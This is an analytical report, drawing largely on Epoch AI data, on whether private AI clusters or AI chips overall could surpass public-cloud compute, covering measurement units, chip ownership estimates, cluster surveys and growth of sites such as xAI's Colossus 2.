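# Whether AI compute clusters could surpass the total compute of public clouds within years

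## The claim and the quantities it compares

AI developers train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors suited to the parallel arithmetic these models need. A large model needs thousands of these chips at once, so companies connect them with fast networks to form AI clusters. Some developers buy their own clusters. Others rent from a public cloud, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns or leases computing capacity and rents it to outside customers. AI clusters have been growing faster than other computing capacity, which has led to the claim that they could have more computing power than the public clouds within years.

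Many of the largest AI clusters are inside public clouds, so comparing the compute of the two requires first deciding which side those clusters count toward. There are two sensible ways to decide, and they produce different claims.

The workload comparison is about the kind of work computers do. It compares all AI chips with the general-purpose servers in public clouds, which run websites, databases and company software. An AI chip in a Microsoft data centre counts on the AI side. The hosting comparison is about whether a developer has to go through a cloud company to get its computing. It compares AI chips in private clusters with AI chips in public clouds, and leaves out general-purpose servers. In a private cluster, the company that uses the chips owns them or leases them without going through a cloud company. In either comparison, the crossover is the date at which the first quantity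 overtakes the second.

Rapid growth in AI chips supports only the workload reading. If cloud companies buy AI chips as fast as everyone else, each shipment brings the workload crossover closer without affecting the hosting crossover. The claim that AI is leaving the cloud also requires private clusters to grow faster than cloud ones, and whether AI work is moving into or out of the cloud has been disputed for some time. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data-centre industry, found that companies were increasingly renting AI computing because the hardware became outdated so quickly, while others were moving AI work back to their own premises because of cost, delay and data privacy.

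No published study seems to make either comparison in exactly these terms. The closest early statement of the workload reading came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 24 May 2023. As Brown (2023) reported in *Nvidia CEO Shares Vision for Overhauling Data Centers*, he told investors that a trillion dollars of installed data-centre infrastructure would move from general-purpose to accelerated computing. His figure measured dollars rather than compute and covered all data centres, not just public clouds. Nvidia also sells accelerated computing hardware, so Huang had a commercial interest in the prediction.

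Under the hosting reading, the closest claim is Elon Musk's boast that xAI, his AI company, would have more AI computing power than everyone else combined within five years. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else* doubted this because rivals were also spending heavily. Musk's claim compares one company with all others, cloud and private alike, so it is much stronger than the hosting comparison needs. Fierce Network's *GenAI is driving private cloud demand that could stall public cloud growth*, which quotes Kendall Clark, the head of a software company that had built its own private GPU cloud, makes a milder claim about the growth of the clouds and doesn't measure which side is larger. The answer therefore has to come from data gathered for other purposes, which use several units and several meanings of "private".

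### What a cluster does, and who rents one out

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a very long series of small steps. Usually, each group of chips takes a share of the training examples and calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups pool their results before the next step begins. One slow link delays every chip, so a training cluster needs a fast network throughout. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, put the training of Llama-3-70B, an openly available model, at 6.4 million chip-hours. That is 730 years on one chip, or about 27 days on one of Microsoft's supercomputers, as the technology writer Simon Bisson reported. Completing 6.4 million chip-hours in 27 days would take roughly 10,000 chips running day and night.

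Running a finished model, called inference, has different requirements from training it. By Russinovich's figures, a model with 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 350 gigabytes of memory, and caches can add more than 40% to that. One copy therefore needs several chips rather than thousands. A cluster that serves the public holds many copies, with little traffic between them, so twenty clusters of 1,000 chips are about as useful for inference as one of 20,000, though much less useful for training. The total number of chips measures how much AI work a group of companies could do, but it is a poor guide to which of them could train the largest models.

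Public clouds contain both sorts of cluster. Microsoft has announced one with more than 4,600 Nvidia GB300 chips for OpenAI's workloads. Nvidia says the cluster's network has two layers, one inside each rack of 72 chips and another connecting the racks. The clusters open to ordinary customers are smaller. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* quotes a Microsoft speaker as saying that their networks span 1,000 to 2,000 servers, but Lockwood thinks the speaker meant chips.

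Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre companies, but lists of them differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that attributes the world's stock of AI chips to companies, names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds Apple and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. "Hyperscaler" and "public cloud" are not interchangeable, because Meta owns a vast number of AI chips but has no cloud division. Even so, data on hyperscalers often have to serve as evidence about public clouds, and vice versa.

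A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that rents out mainly AI chips, and CoreWeave is the best-known. It is also unclear exactly which companies belong in this group. Futuriom's *AI, GPU Clouds, and Neoclouds in the Age of Inference* (2025) notes that some older alternatives to the big clouds, such as Cloudflare and Vultr, dislike the label because they offered a wider range of services before the AI boom. Heim and colleagues avoid this problem by treating "cloud" as the name of a business model. They prefer "compute provider", their term for any company that supplies large-scale computing to AI developers, including companies like Meta that mostly supply themselves.

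### Units

The simplest unit is the chip, and it ages badly, because each generation does more work than the last. Epoch AI therefore counts in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100 of 2022. The conversion takes a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, divides it by the H100's rate of about 2 × 10^15 per second, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

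Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3.

Numerical precision matters because a chip's speed depends on it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists the peak rates of recent Nvidia chips separately for numbers of 4 to 64 bits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*. That is half its 8-bit rate. Epoch AI falls back on the 16-bit rate for chips without an 8-bit mode, so an older chip that equalled the H100 at 16 bits would count as half an H100, even for a user who worked only at 16 bits. These are also peak rates, which no fleet sustains.

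A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 H100s has twice as many chips as one of 50,000 TPUv7s, but the TPU fleet is larger in H100-equivalents, at 115,000 to 100,000. If an H100 draws a round 700 watts and a TPUv7 1,000, the H100 fleet uses more power, at 70 megawatts (MW) to 50. The rankings are all correct, but they compare different quantities, so the slope of a trend that mixes old and new fleets depends on the unit.

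A figure in megawatts can refer to the chips alone, to all the computing equipment, or to the whole facility. The figure for the computing equipment, called IT power, is the peak draw of chips, servers and network, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts the draw of a whole AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would give the two fleets 140 and 100 MW. When the AI developer Anthropic leased xAI's Colossus 1 cluster, the announced figures were more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, according to the list of sources behind State of AI Report's *Compute Index*. That is about 1,400 watts a chip, which is consistent with Epoch AI's ratio for a cluster made up mostly of H100s and their close successor, the H200.

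Converting power back to computing requires knowing which chips draw the power. In the invented fleets, a megawatt of chip power yields about 1,400 H100-equivalents from the older chip and 2,300 from the newer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* has annual power figures for OpenAI and converts them by assuming that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia sold that year. This assumption is reasonable for a company that rents mainly Nvidia chips on long contracts, but would be much less so for one that relies on TPUs.

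Spending is the least precise measure. Budgets include land and buildings as well as chips, and a company that designs its own chips gets a different amount of computing per dollar than one that pays Nvidia's price. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang predicts data center spend will double* reports that Huang made a related point at the World Government Summit in Dubai, arguing that because computers get faster, future needs cannot be estimated by multiplying today's machines.

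The best unit depends on the comparison. H100-equivalents suit the hosting comparison, where both sides consist of AI chips. They suit the workload comparison badly, because general-purpose processors can do 8-bit arithmetic but hardly anyone buys them for it, and counting peak operations would put AI chips ahead almost by definition. IT power is fairer for comparing workloads, since both kinds of machine draw electricity. But a database server and an AI chip do such different work with each watt that "more computing power" is a slightly odd description of the result.

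Whatever the unit, a count also needs a rule for when to start including a chip. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) states that "a GPU order is not a cluster" and separates chips that are running from those being installed and those that companies have only announced. Epoch AI counts chips from when the chip-maker books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

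### Owner, operator, user, location

It is easy to confuse who owns a cluster's chips, who operates its building, who uses its capacity, and where it is located. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips, Crusoe built the data halls and is the landlord, and OpenAI uses the machines.

Every company that sells, owns, rents or uses a cluster has reason to announce it as its own. *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* (Bajarin, 2026) traces how a single cluster is reported. The manufacturer books a sale, the neocloud that bought the machines reports an asset, the hyperscaler that rents them reports a lease commitment, and the AI developer that uses them includes them in its announced pipeline of gigawatts. Anyone who adds up these announcements counts the cluster four times. Bajarin proposes counting by owner, since each machine has only one.

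That removes the double counting but leaves the hosting comparison unresolved. Epoch AI also counts by owner, and it warns that ownership is not the same as use. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its own products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI cannot say which use is the largest. In the hosting comparison, the chips Google keeps for itself belong on the private side and those it rents out belong on the cloud side, but a count by owner gives only their total.

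A cluster's classification can also change while its hardware stays the same. Colossus 1 was clearly a private cluster while xAI both owned and used it. Since May 2026, Anthropic has leased it from SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. If renting out a machine of that size makes SpaceX a cloud company, Colossus 1 is now part of the public cloud. Otherwise it is still a private cluster, used under a direct lease.

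The word "private" is also ambiguous. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of individual clusters, calls a cluster private when its owner is a company rather than a government or university, so Microsoft's Azure counts as private. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists private company clusters and cloud regions in separate columns of its table of countries, but describes cloud providers in Malaysia as having "private data-center and accelerator capacity".

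Whether AI clusters could surpass public clouds depends on how the two are defined, as a hypothetical site shows. Suppose a property company runs a building that draws 100 MW in total. A neocloud leases the building and fills it with AI chips, and a single AI developer has reserved all of them for five years. If half the power goes to the chips, as in Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the site holds about 71,000 H100s or 50,000 TPUv7s (115,000 H100-equivalents).

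Epoch AI would attribute the invented site to the neocloud and so count it as cloud capacity, but the site exactly fits the standard US National Institute of Standards and Technology description of a private cloud. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) classifies a cloud by the people it serves, a feature that Microsoft's *An Inconvenient Truth of the NIST Definition of Cloud Computing, SP 800-145* highlights. A public cloud is open to the general public, while a private cloud serves one organisation exclusively, though a third party may own it and keep it off the premises (wording reproduced in the InterPARES Trust glossary). The market analysts at Synergy, whose figures appear in Data Center Frontier's *Analysts*, divide capacity into hyperscale, colocation (space in a shared or leased building) and on-premise. They would probably file the site under colocation,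 which doesn't show whether it is cloud or private capacity.

A dedicated cluster is a site that a cloud company owns and has built or reserved for one customer. It counts as public cloud in the hosting comparison, which classifies sites by ownership. Moving 100 MW from the cloud column to the private column changes the gap between them by 200 MW, because it subtracts 100 from one and adds 100 to the other. If dedicated clusters make up a large part of AI capacity, their classification could decide the hosting comparison before anyone has measured growth, so a careful count would report them separately.

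The workload comparison avoids this problem because it counts an AI chip as AI compute no matter who owns it. However, it lacks a figure for the size of the clouds' general-purpose fleet.

| | Workload comparison | Hosting comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | AI chips anywhere, against general-purpose servers in public clouds | AI chips in private clusters, against AI chips in public clouds |
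| What it needs measured | IT power of all AI clusters; IT power of the clouds' general-purpose servers | H100-equivalents by owner and by user, with dedicated clusters on a separate line |
| Why it matters for oversight | Shows how much computing can train and run AI models, and whether figures for the cloud industry still describe mostly ordinary computing | Shows how much AI work passes through a cloud company that could identify the customer, keep records or cut off access |

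## Counts of AI chips sold, and who owns them

Both comparisons require an estimate of the world's stock of AI chips, and the hosting comparison also requires data on who owns them. Chip companies seldom say how many chips they sell. The most complete public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the other large vendors from 2024. Epoch AI infers most of the chip counts from financial figures.

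### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power. Every quarter it reports its revenue from data-centre computing hardware, which rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter to April 2025, for instance, they said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, made up nearly 70% of the total. Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of chips sold, and converts that number to H100-equivalents.

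Suppose Nvidia earned $10 billion from the B200, a Blackwell chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At $37,000 each, that is 270,000 chips, or about 680,000 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia doesn't publish what its customers pay. Epoch AI estimates from press reports and analysts that a B200 sells for $33,000 to $42,000, which would put the total between about 600,000 and 770,000 H100-equivalents.

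Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a price at random from the range, does the same for the other uncertain inputs, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result as the headline figure and the middle 90% of results as the interval. Most intervals in its data extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. They cover only the uncertainties included in the model.

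Google's chips are harder to count because Google doesn't sell them on the open market. It designs its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing Google's spending on them by the price per chip. It estimates from Broadcom's accounts that Google spent about $12 billion in 2025, and it estimates the price by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the parts. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPUv7, but one research firm put it at $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips.

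In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, largely by looking at two big Amazon data centres and guessing what share of the fleet they held. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI switched to that figure. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the first estimate was too high by over 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is under 4% of the world stock but more than xAI's entire fleet at the time, so an error of this size could distort comparisons between particular owners.

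The Nvidia estimate has held up better. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures. Some of that agreement is circular, because Epoch AI had raised its assumed prices for the older generation partly in response to the same disclosure. The 15% shortfall on Blackwell is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be.

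### The size of the stock and its growth

By the end of 2025, vendors had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower figure of more than 15 million, but it relied on Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025 and so missed most of the year's last quarter.

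The workload comparison uses IT power, so the chip stock has to be converted to that measure. The chips in the earlier count would draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), excluding servers and networks. Epoch AI estimates that chips account for 48% to 62% of IT power, depending on the model, in the Nvidia fleet of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. If the same ratios hold worldwide, 10 GW of chips means 16 to 21 GW of IT power, and the figure for the end of the year would be higher.

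The most quoted growth rate for AI chip sales is 3.3 times a year, which Epoch AI got by fitting an exponential trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since 2022. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1, and at 3.3 sales double about every seven months. This is the growth rate of sales, not of the accumulated stock. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at that rate too. If sales growth slows, growth in the stock also slows, but later.

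Sales growth has slowed. According to a later update from Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had set off. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates that finding to 29 October 2026, and its entry from 18 November puts the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6 times. The figure of 3.3 therefore includes an exceptional year, and 2.5 better describes the recent pace. There are signs that growth is still slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in its sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

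For the hosting comparison, this rate matters much less than how the chips are divided among their owners.

### Chips that are sold but not yet running

Nvidia often delivers its chips to a server manufacturer and books the revenue at that point. The manufacturer builds them into servers and ships these to a data centre, where workers install them and connect the power. In May 2025 CoreWeave told investors that installation took about three months. By the end of that year it was giving the time in weeks.

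Epoch AI has no direct worldwide measurement of the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, so it tries two values. With a delay of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. With a delay of two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. A short delay makes a large difference because the industry was growing quickly, with a fifth of all the computing power in the count sold in the final three months.

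The lag matters a good deal when comparing AI chips with general-purpose servers, because most of those servers are presumably already running. It largely cancels out in the hosting comparison if cloud companies and private owners take about equally long to install their chips.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

TPUs and Trainiums are easy to assign because Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainiums until the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company doesn't publish what each customer bought. But it has told investors several times that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and assumes Nvidia also includes Meta when it refers to "hyperscalers".

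Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using estimates from financial and industry analysts. On average, the analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Estimates for 2025 were not available, so Epoch AI checked the 2024 figures against the companies' reported capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11%, the share of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI thought this unlikely during an AI boom and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

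There is also a correction for price. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less than other customers, so they get more chips for each dollar. If they buy a share *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, the number they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If buyers with half of the market get a 10% discount, their share of chips is about 1.06 times their share of revenue (0.95 ÷ 0.90).

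Epoch AI estimates the holdings of two smaller owners, xAI and CoreWeave, from the capacity of their data centres. It estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the capacity of the company's two sites near Memphis. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW at the end of 2024, from which Epoch AI calculates the power per chip. For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power, which reached 850 MW in December. If it bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, it had about 781,000 H100-equivalents installed, or 852,000 including those still waiting for electricity. At typical rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned $4.93 billion during the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

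Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share covers Huawei's chips and the slower chips that American vendors designed to comply with US export rules. Chips not attributed to Chinese companies or another named owner are classed as "other".

### The hyperscalers' growing share

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. This rise could reflect growth in either private clusters or public clouds, because the five include Meta, which has no cloud to rent out, and Google, which keeps a large part of its chips for itself. Private clusters would have gained share if the whole rise had come from Meta, but lost share if it had come from Microsoft's purchases for Azure.

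The share held by everyone outside the five fell from 37% to 29%, but this also helps little, because that group includes CoreWeave and dozens of other neoclouds, which count as public clouds too. At most, the data weigh against one version of the move to private clusters, in which AI developers and ordinary companies buy their own chips faster than the hyperscalers do. Even this may be changing, as Epoch AI notes that Nvidia reported that customers other than hyperscalers had led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

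### The hosting comparison at the end of 2025

Epoch AI doesn't make the hosting comparison itself, but its estimates allow a rough one. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI cites Google's finance chief as saying that around half of the company's computing capacity would go to its cloud business in 2025. That leaves about 2.5 million for Google's own use. Meta owned 2.3 million and xAI about 0.6 million.

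2.5 + 2.3 + 0.6 = 5.4 million, and 5.4 ÷ 20 = 27%

About 27% of the world's AI computing power was identifiably outside the public clouds. The other 73% includes many chips whose use is unknown, so it was not necessarily all in public clouds. Private clusters would already have matched the clouds if 4.6 million of the remaining 14.6 million H100-equivalents, or nearly a third, were also private.

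The table shows where those chips might be. The first column of figures contains Epoch AI's estimates or differences between them. The last column relies on deliberately generous assumptions about how much is private, which are not Epoch AI's.

| Owner | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 (millions) | Identifiably private | Private on generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
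| Meta | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | 0 | 2.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese owners | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Other | 3.3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20.0 | 5.4 (27%) | 10.9 (about 55%) |

The biggest unknown is how many of their chips Microsoft and Amazon use themselves. Both develop their own models and build AI into their products, but neither reports how many chips this takes. Epoch AI presumes that their internal labs use much less than those at Google and Meta. Oracle mainly rents its chips out. The last column is based on the assumption that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle use a third of their chips themselves. That is probably too high, but each 10% of their chips that they use themselves adds about 3.5 percentage points to the private share.

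There is no breakdown by company for the Chinese owners. Some of them run clouds and others mostly use their chips themselves, so the private share of their 1.0 million could be anywhere from none to all.

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own a majority of the Nvidia chips in the "Other" category. Many of these chips are probably part of what Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", national projects that made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote these projects, but companies usually own them, and many of those companies are themselves neoclouds. The category also includes private compute such as Tesla's, which had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, only 0.6% of the world total. This report generously assumes that half of the category is private.

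The remaining doubt is whether some of Google's cloud chips should count as private. The half of Google's capacity that goes to its cloud business includes both chips it rents out and chips that run its own Gemini models for business customers. A strict definition of "private cluster" would include the chips running Gemini, because Google is running its own model on its own hardware, although its accounts put them under cloud. Nobody outside Google knows how many there are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts everything that Google's AI laboratory uses at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so the part that serves cloud customers must be smaller than that. The table assumes 0.5 million.

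If all the generous assumptions were right, which is unlikely, private clusters would be slightly ahead, at about 55%. Counting only half of each addition gives a private share of 41%. So the public clouds were probably still ahead at the end of 2025, but by a smaller margin than a private share of 27% would give them, and the data don't quite rule out a tie.

The 27% itself doesn't move much when its inputs change:

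- Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. At the bottom of that interval, the private share is 26%.
- Google's "around half" was a forecast about computing capacity in general, which may include ordinary servers. If 60% of its AI chips went to the cloud business, the share would be about 25%.
- About a fifth of Meta's total is AMD chips, and Epoch AI's figure for those in 2025 extends one research firm's estimate for 2024. Even a large error there would shift the result by only a percentage point or so.
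- With a lag of one quarter, Google had 4 million running and the world 16 million. Taking a fifth off Meta's total as well, and leaving xAI's alone because Epoch AI measured it from running sites, gives 28%.

Ownership has become harder to determine since then. Anthropic, which had rented nearly all its computing, ordered $21 billion worth of its own TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 TPUv7s. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice xAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and they count as private compute if Anthropic owns and uses them. However, Epoch AI describes the ownership of what seems to be the data centre for these chips as complicated. SpaceX has also started renting capacity to Google as well as to Anthropic, so more of xAI's chips may no longer count as private.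 According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Because Anthropic now buys TPUs directly, it is no longer safe to assume that Google owns them all.

### What the counts miss

Smuggling affects estimates of who owns the chips more than estimates of how many there are. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia sold them before they were smuggled. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so the count for "other" owners is too high and the count for China is too low. If 1.6 million were smuggled, nearly half of the chips counted under "other" would be in China. China recorded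 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. In its January 2026 data, the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

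Leaving out small vendors creates a gap of similar size. Epoch AI believes that the chips it doesn't track, including those of Intel, Cerebras and Groq, make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it says its research on most of these companies was fairly shallow. The omission of Meta's self-designed chips matters for the hosting comparison. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of them, and all would count as private, but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

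The most serious limitation of these counts may be their unit, because H100-equivalents measure chips' theoretical performance rather than what they achieve in practice. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A count in H100-equivalents would miss much of the growth in agent capacity.

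## Surveys of individual AI clusters

Researchers survey AI clusters by looking for sites one at a time and adding up what they find, so their surveys can show where chips are and how many of them work together, unlike counts of chips sold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, lists just over 500 clusters from the start of 2019 to early 2025.

### Finding the clusters

According to *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the dataset, the researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out the clusters mentioned in the resulting articles. They added names from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and from marketplaces that rent out GPUs. Then they looked up each cluster by hand to find its chips, owner, location and starting date.

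A cluster qualifies if, when it began running, it had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading cluster, so the threshold rises over time. In early 2019 the leading cluster was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips, and a cluster needed about 280 chips of the same kind to qualify. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, and the threshold had risen to 2,000 much faster chips. If ordinary cloud customers rent clusters of 1,000 to 2,000 chips, as Lockwood's reading of Microsoft's figures implies, the threshold may now exclude much of what public clouds offer them.

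Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10% to 20% of the capacity that meets their definition. Their data covers about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and they know little about TPUs because Google rarely publicises its clusters. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are. Adding a single large cluster can shift the overall distribution, so Pilz and colleagues don't break their results down by company, though the hosting comparison would need that breakdown.

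Some entries also rest on thin evidence. In its published table of the dataset, Epoch AI lists an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s as existing, but notes that Oracle may only have been advertising its ability to build one. It also lists a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, with 100,000 H100s in October 2024, enough to tie for the largest in the world, but describes the evidence as almost all inference and rumour. It later estimated that the site had only 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025.

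### The growth of the largest clusters

Among the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's ten most powerful when they began running, peak 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power needs doubled each year, and hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9. Summit needed 13 MW and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while Colossus needed about 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware.

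The growth rate depends on where the series begins. Colossus had a little over 50 times the computing power that Summit had six years earlier, or growth of only about 1.9 times a year, which means doubling every thirteen months. The fitted trend is steeper because it starts in 2019 and leaves out Summit and several other large machines from 2017 and 2018, for which there was too little data. Those machines mostly did scientific research, so there is a case for leaving them out, but the fitted doubling time of nine months describes the AI boom better than it describes the whole period.

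Epoch AI has since built a second dataset, which covers data centres and relies heavily on satellite images and building permits. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and its capacity limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI uses the equipment to estimate IT power, then converts that to compute based on the chips the owner mostly buys. If a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI counts those instead. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

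The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found in June 2026. That means it is growing 3.3-fold a year, faster than the older figure of 2.5. The new rate is based on only ten record-holding points. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, 90% of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1, a range that includes the older figure. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

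### From Colossus to Colossus 2

xAI switched on the first Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s and had doubled the number of chips by February 2025. The site grew a little more after that. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* put it at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power in June 2026, by which time Anthropic was renting all of it.

Most of the later growth happened at another site in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the site's construction. Workers began clearing land at the end of February 2025. By September the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and gas turbines stood just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. The first 110,000 chips were running in October, less than eight months after the clearing began. Another 110,000 were running by April 2026 and 220,000 more by mid-June, bringing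 the site to 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW.

The chip numbers come from the prospectus that SpaceX, xAI's new owner, filed with US regulators. Epoch AI checked them against the cooling and power equipment it could see. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of computing and the power supply about 900 MW. These figures are only 5% to 10% below the estimate based on the filing, even though SpaceX had reason to make the site sound large.

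By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, making it the largest known site on both measures. Extending June's trend line to that date gives almost the same computing power. But a copy of the records from three days earlier still listed the site at 946 MW, behind Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. A change in the records may therefore show when Epoch AI updated them rather than when the chips started running.

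Identifying the largest site requires a judgement about which buildings to count together. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre. The two Colossus sites are about 11 km apart, based on the rounded coordinates in its cluster table. Epoch AI lists them separately, but together they would hold about 1.75 million H100-equivalents.

### The extrapolation to 2030

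*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extended its growth rates to June 2030. The leading cluster would then have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power. Its 16-bit performance would be 2 × 10^22 operations per second, equal to 20 million H100s. That is roughly the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

So far, the largest site is ahead of this path. Growing 2.5 times a year, the 200,000 H100-equivalents Colossus had in March 2025 would reach about 1 million by the end of November 2026, and Colossus 2 had about 50% more than that by then. Reaching 20 million by mid-2030 would now take growth of 2.1 times a year, which is slower than either measured rate.

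The 9 GW figure includes cooling and Epoch AI's IT power figures don't, so comparing them requires an adjustment. Adding 40%, Epoch AI's default allowance for companies other than the hyperscalers, brings Colossus 2 to about 1.7 GW. The power of the largest site would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 each year to reach 9 GW in time.

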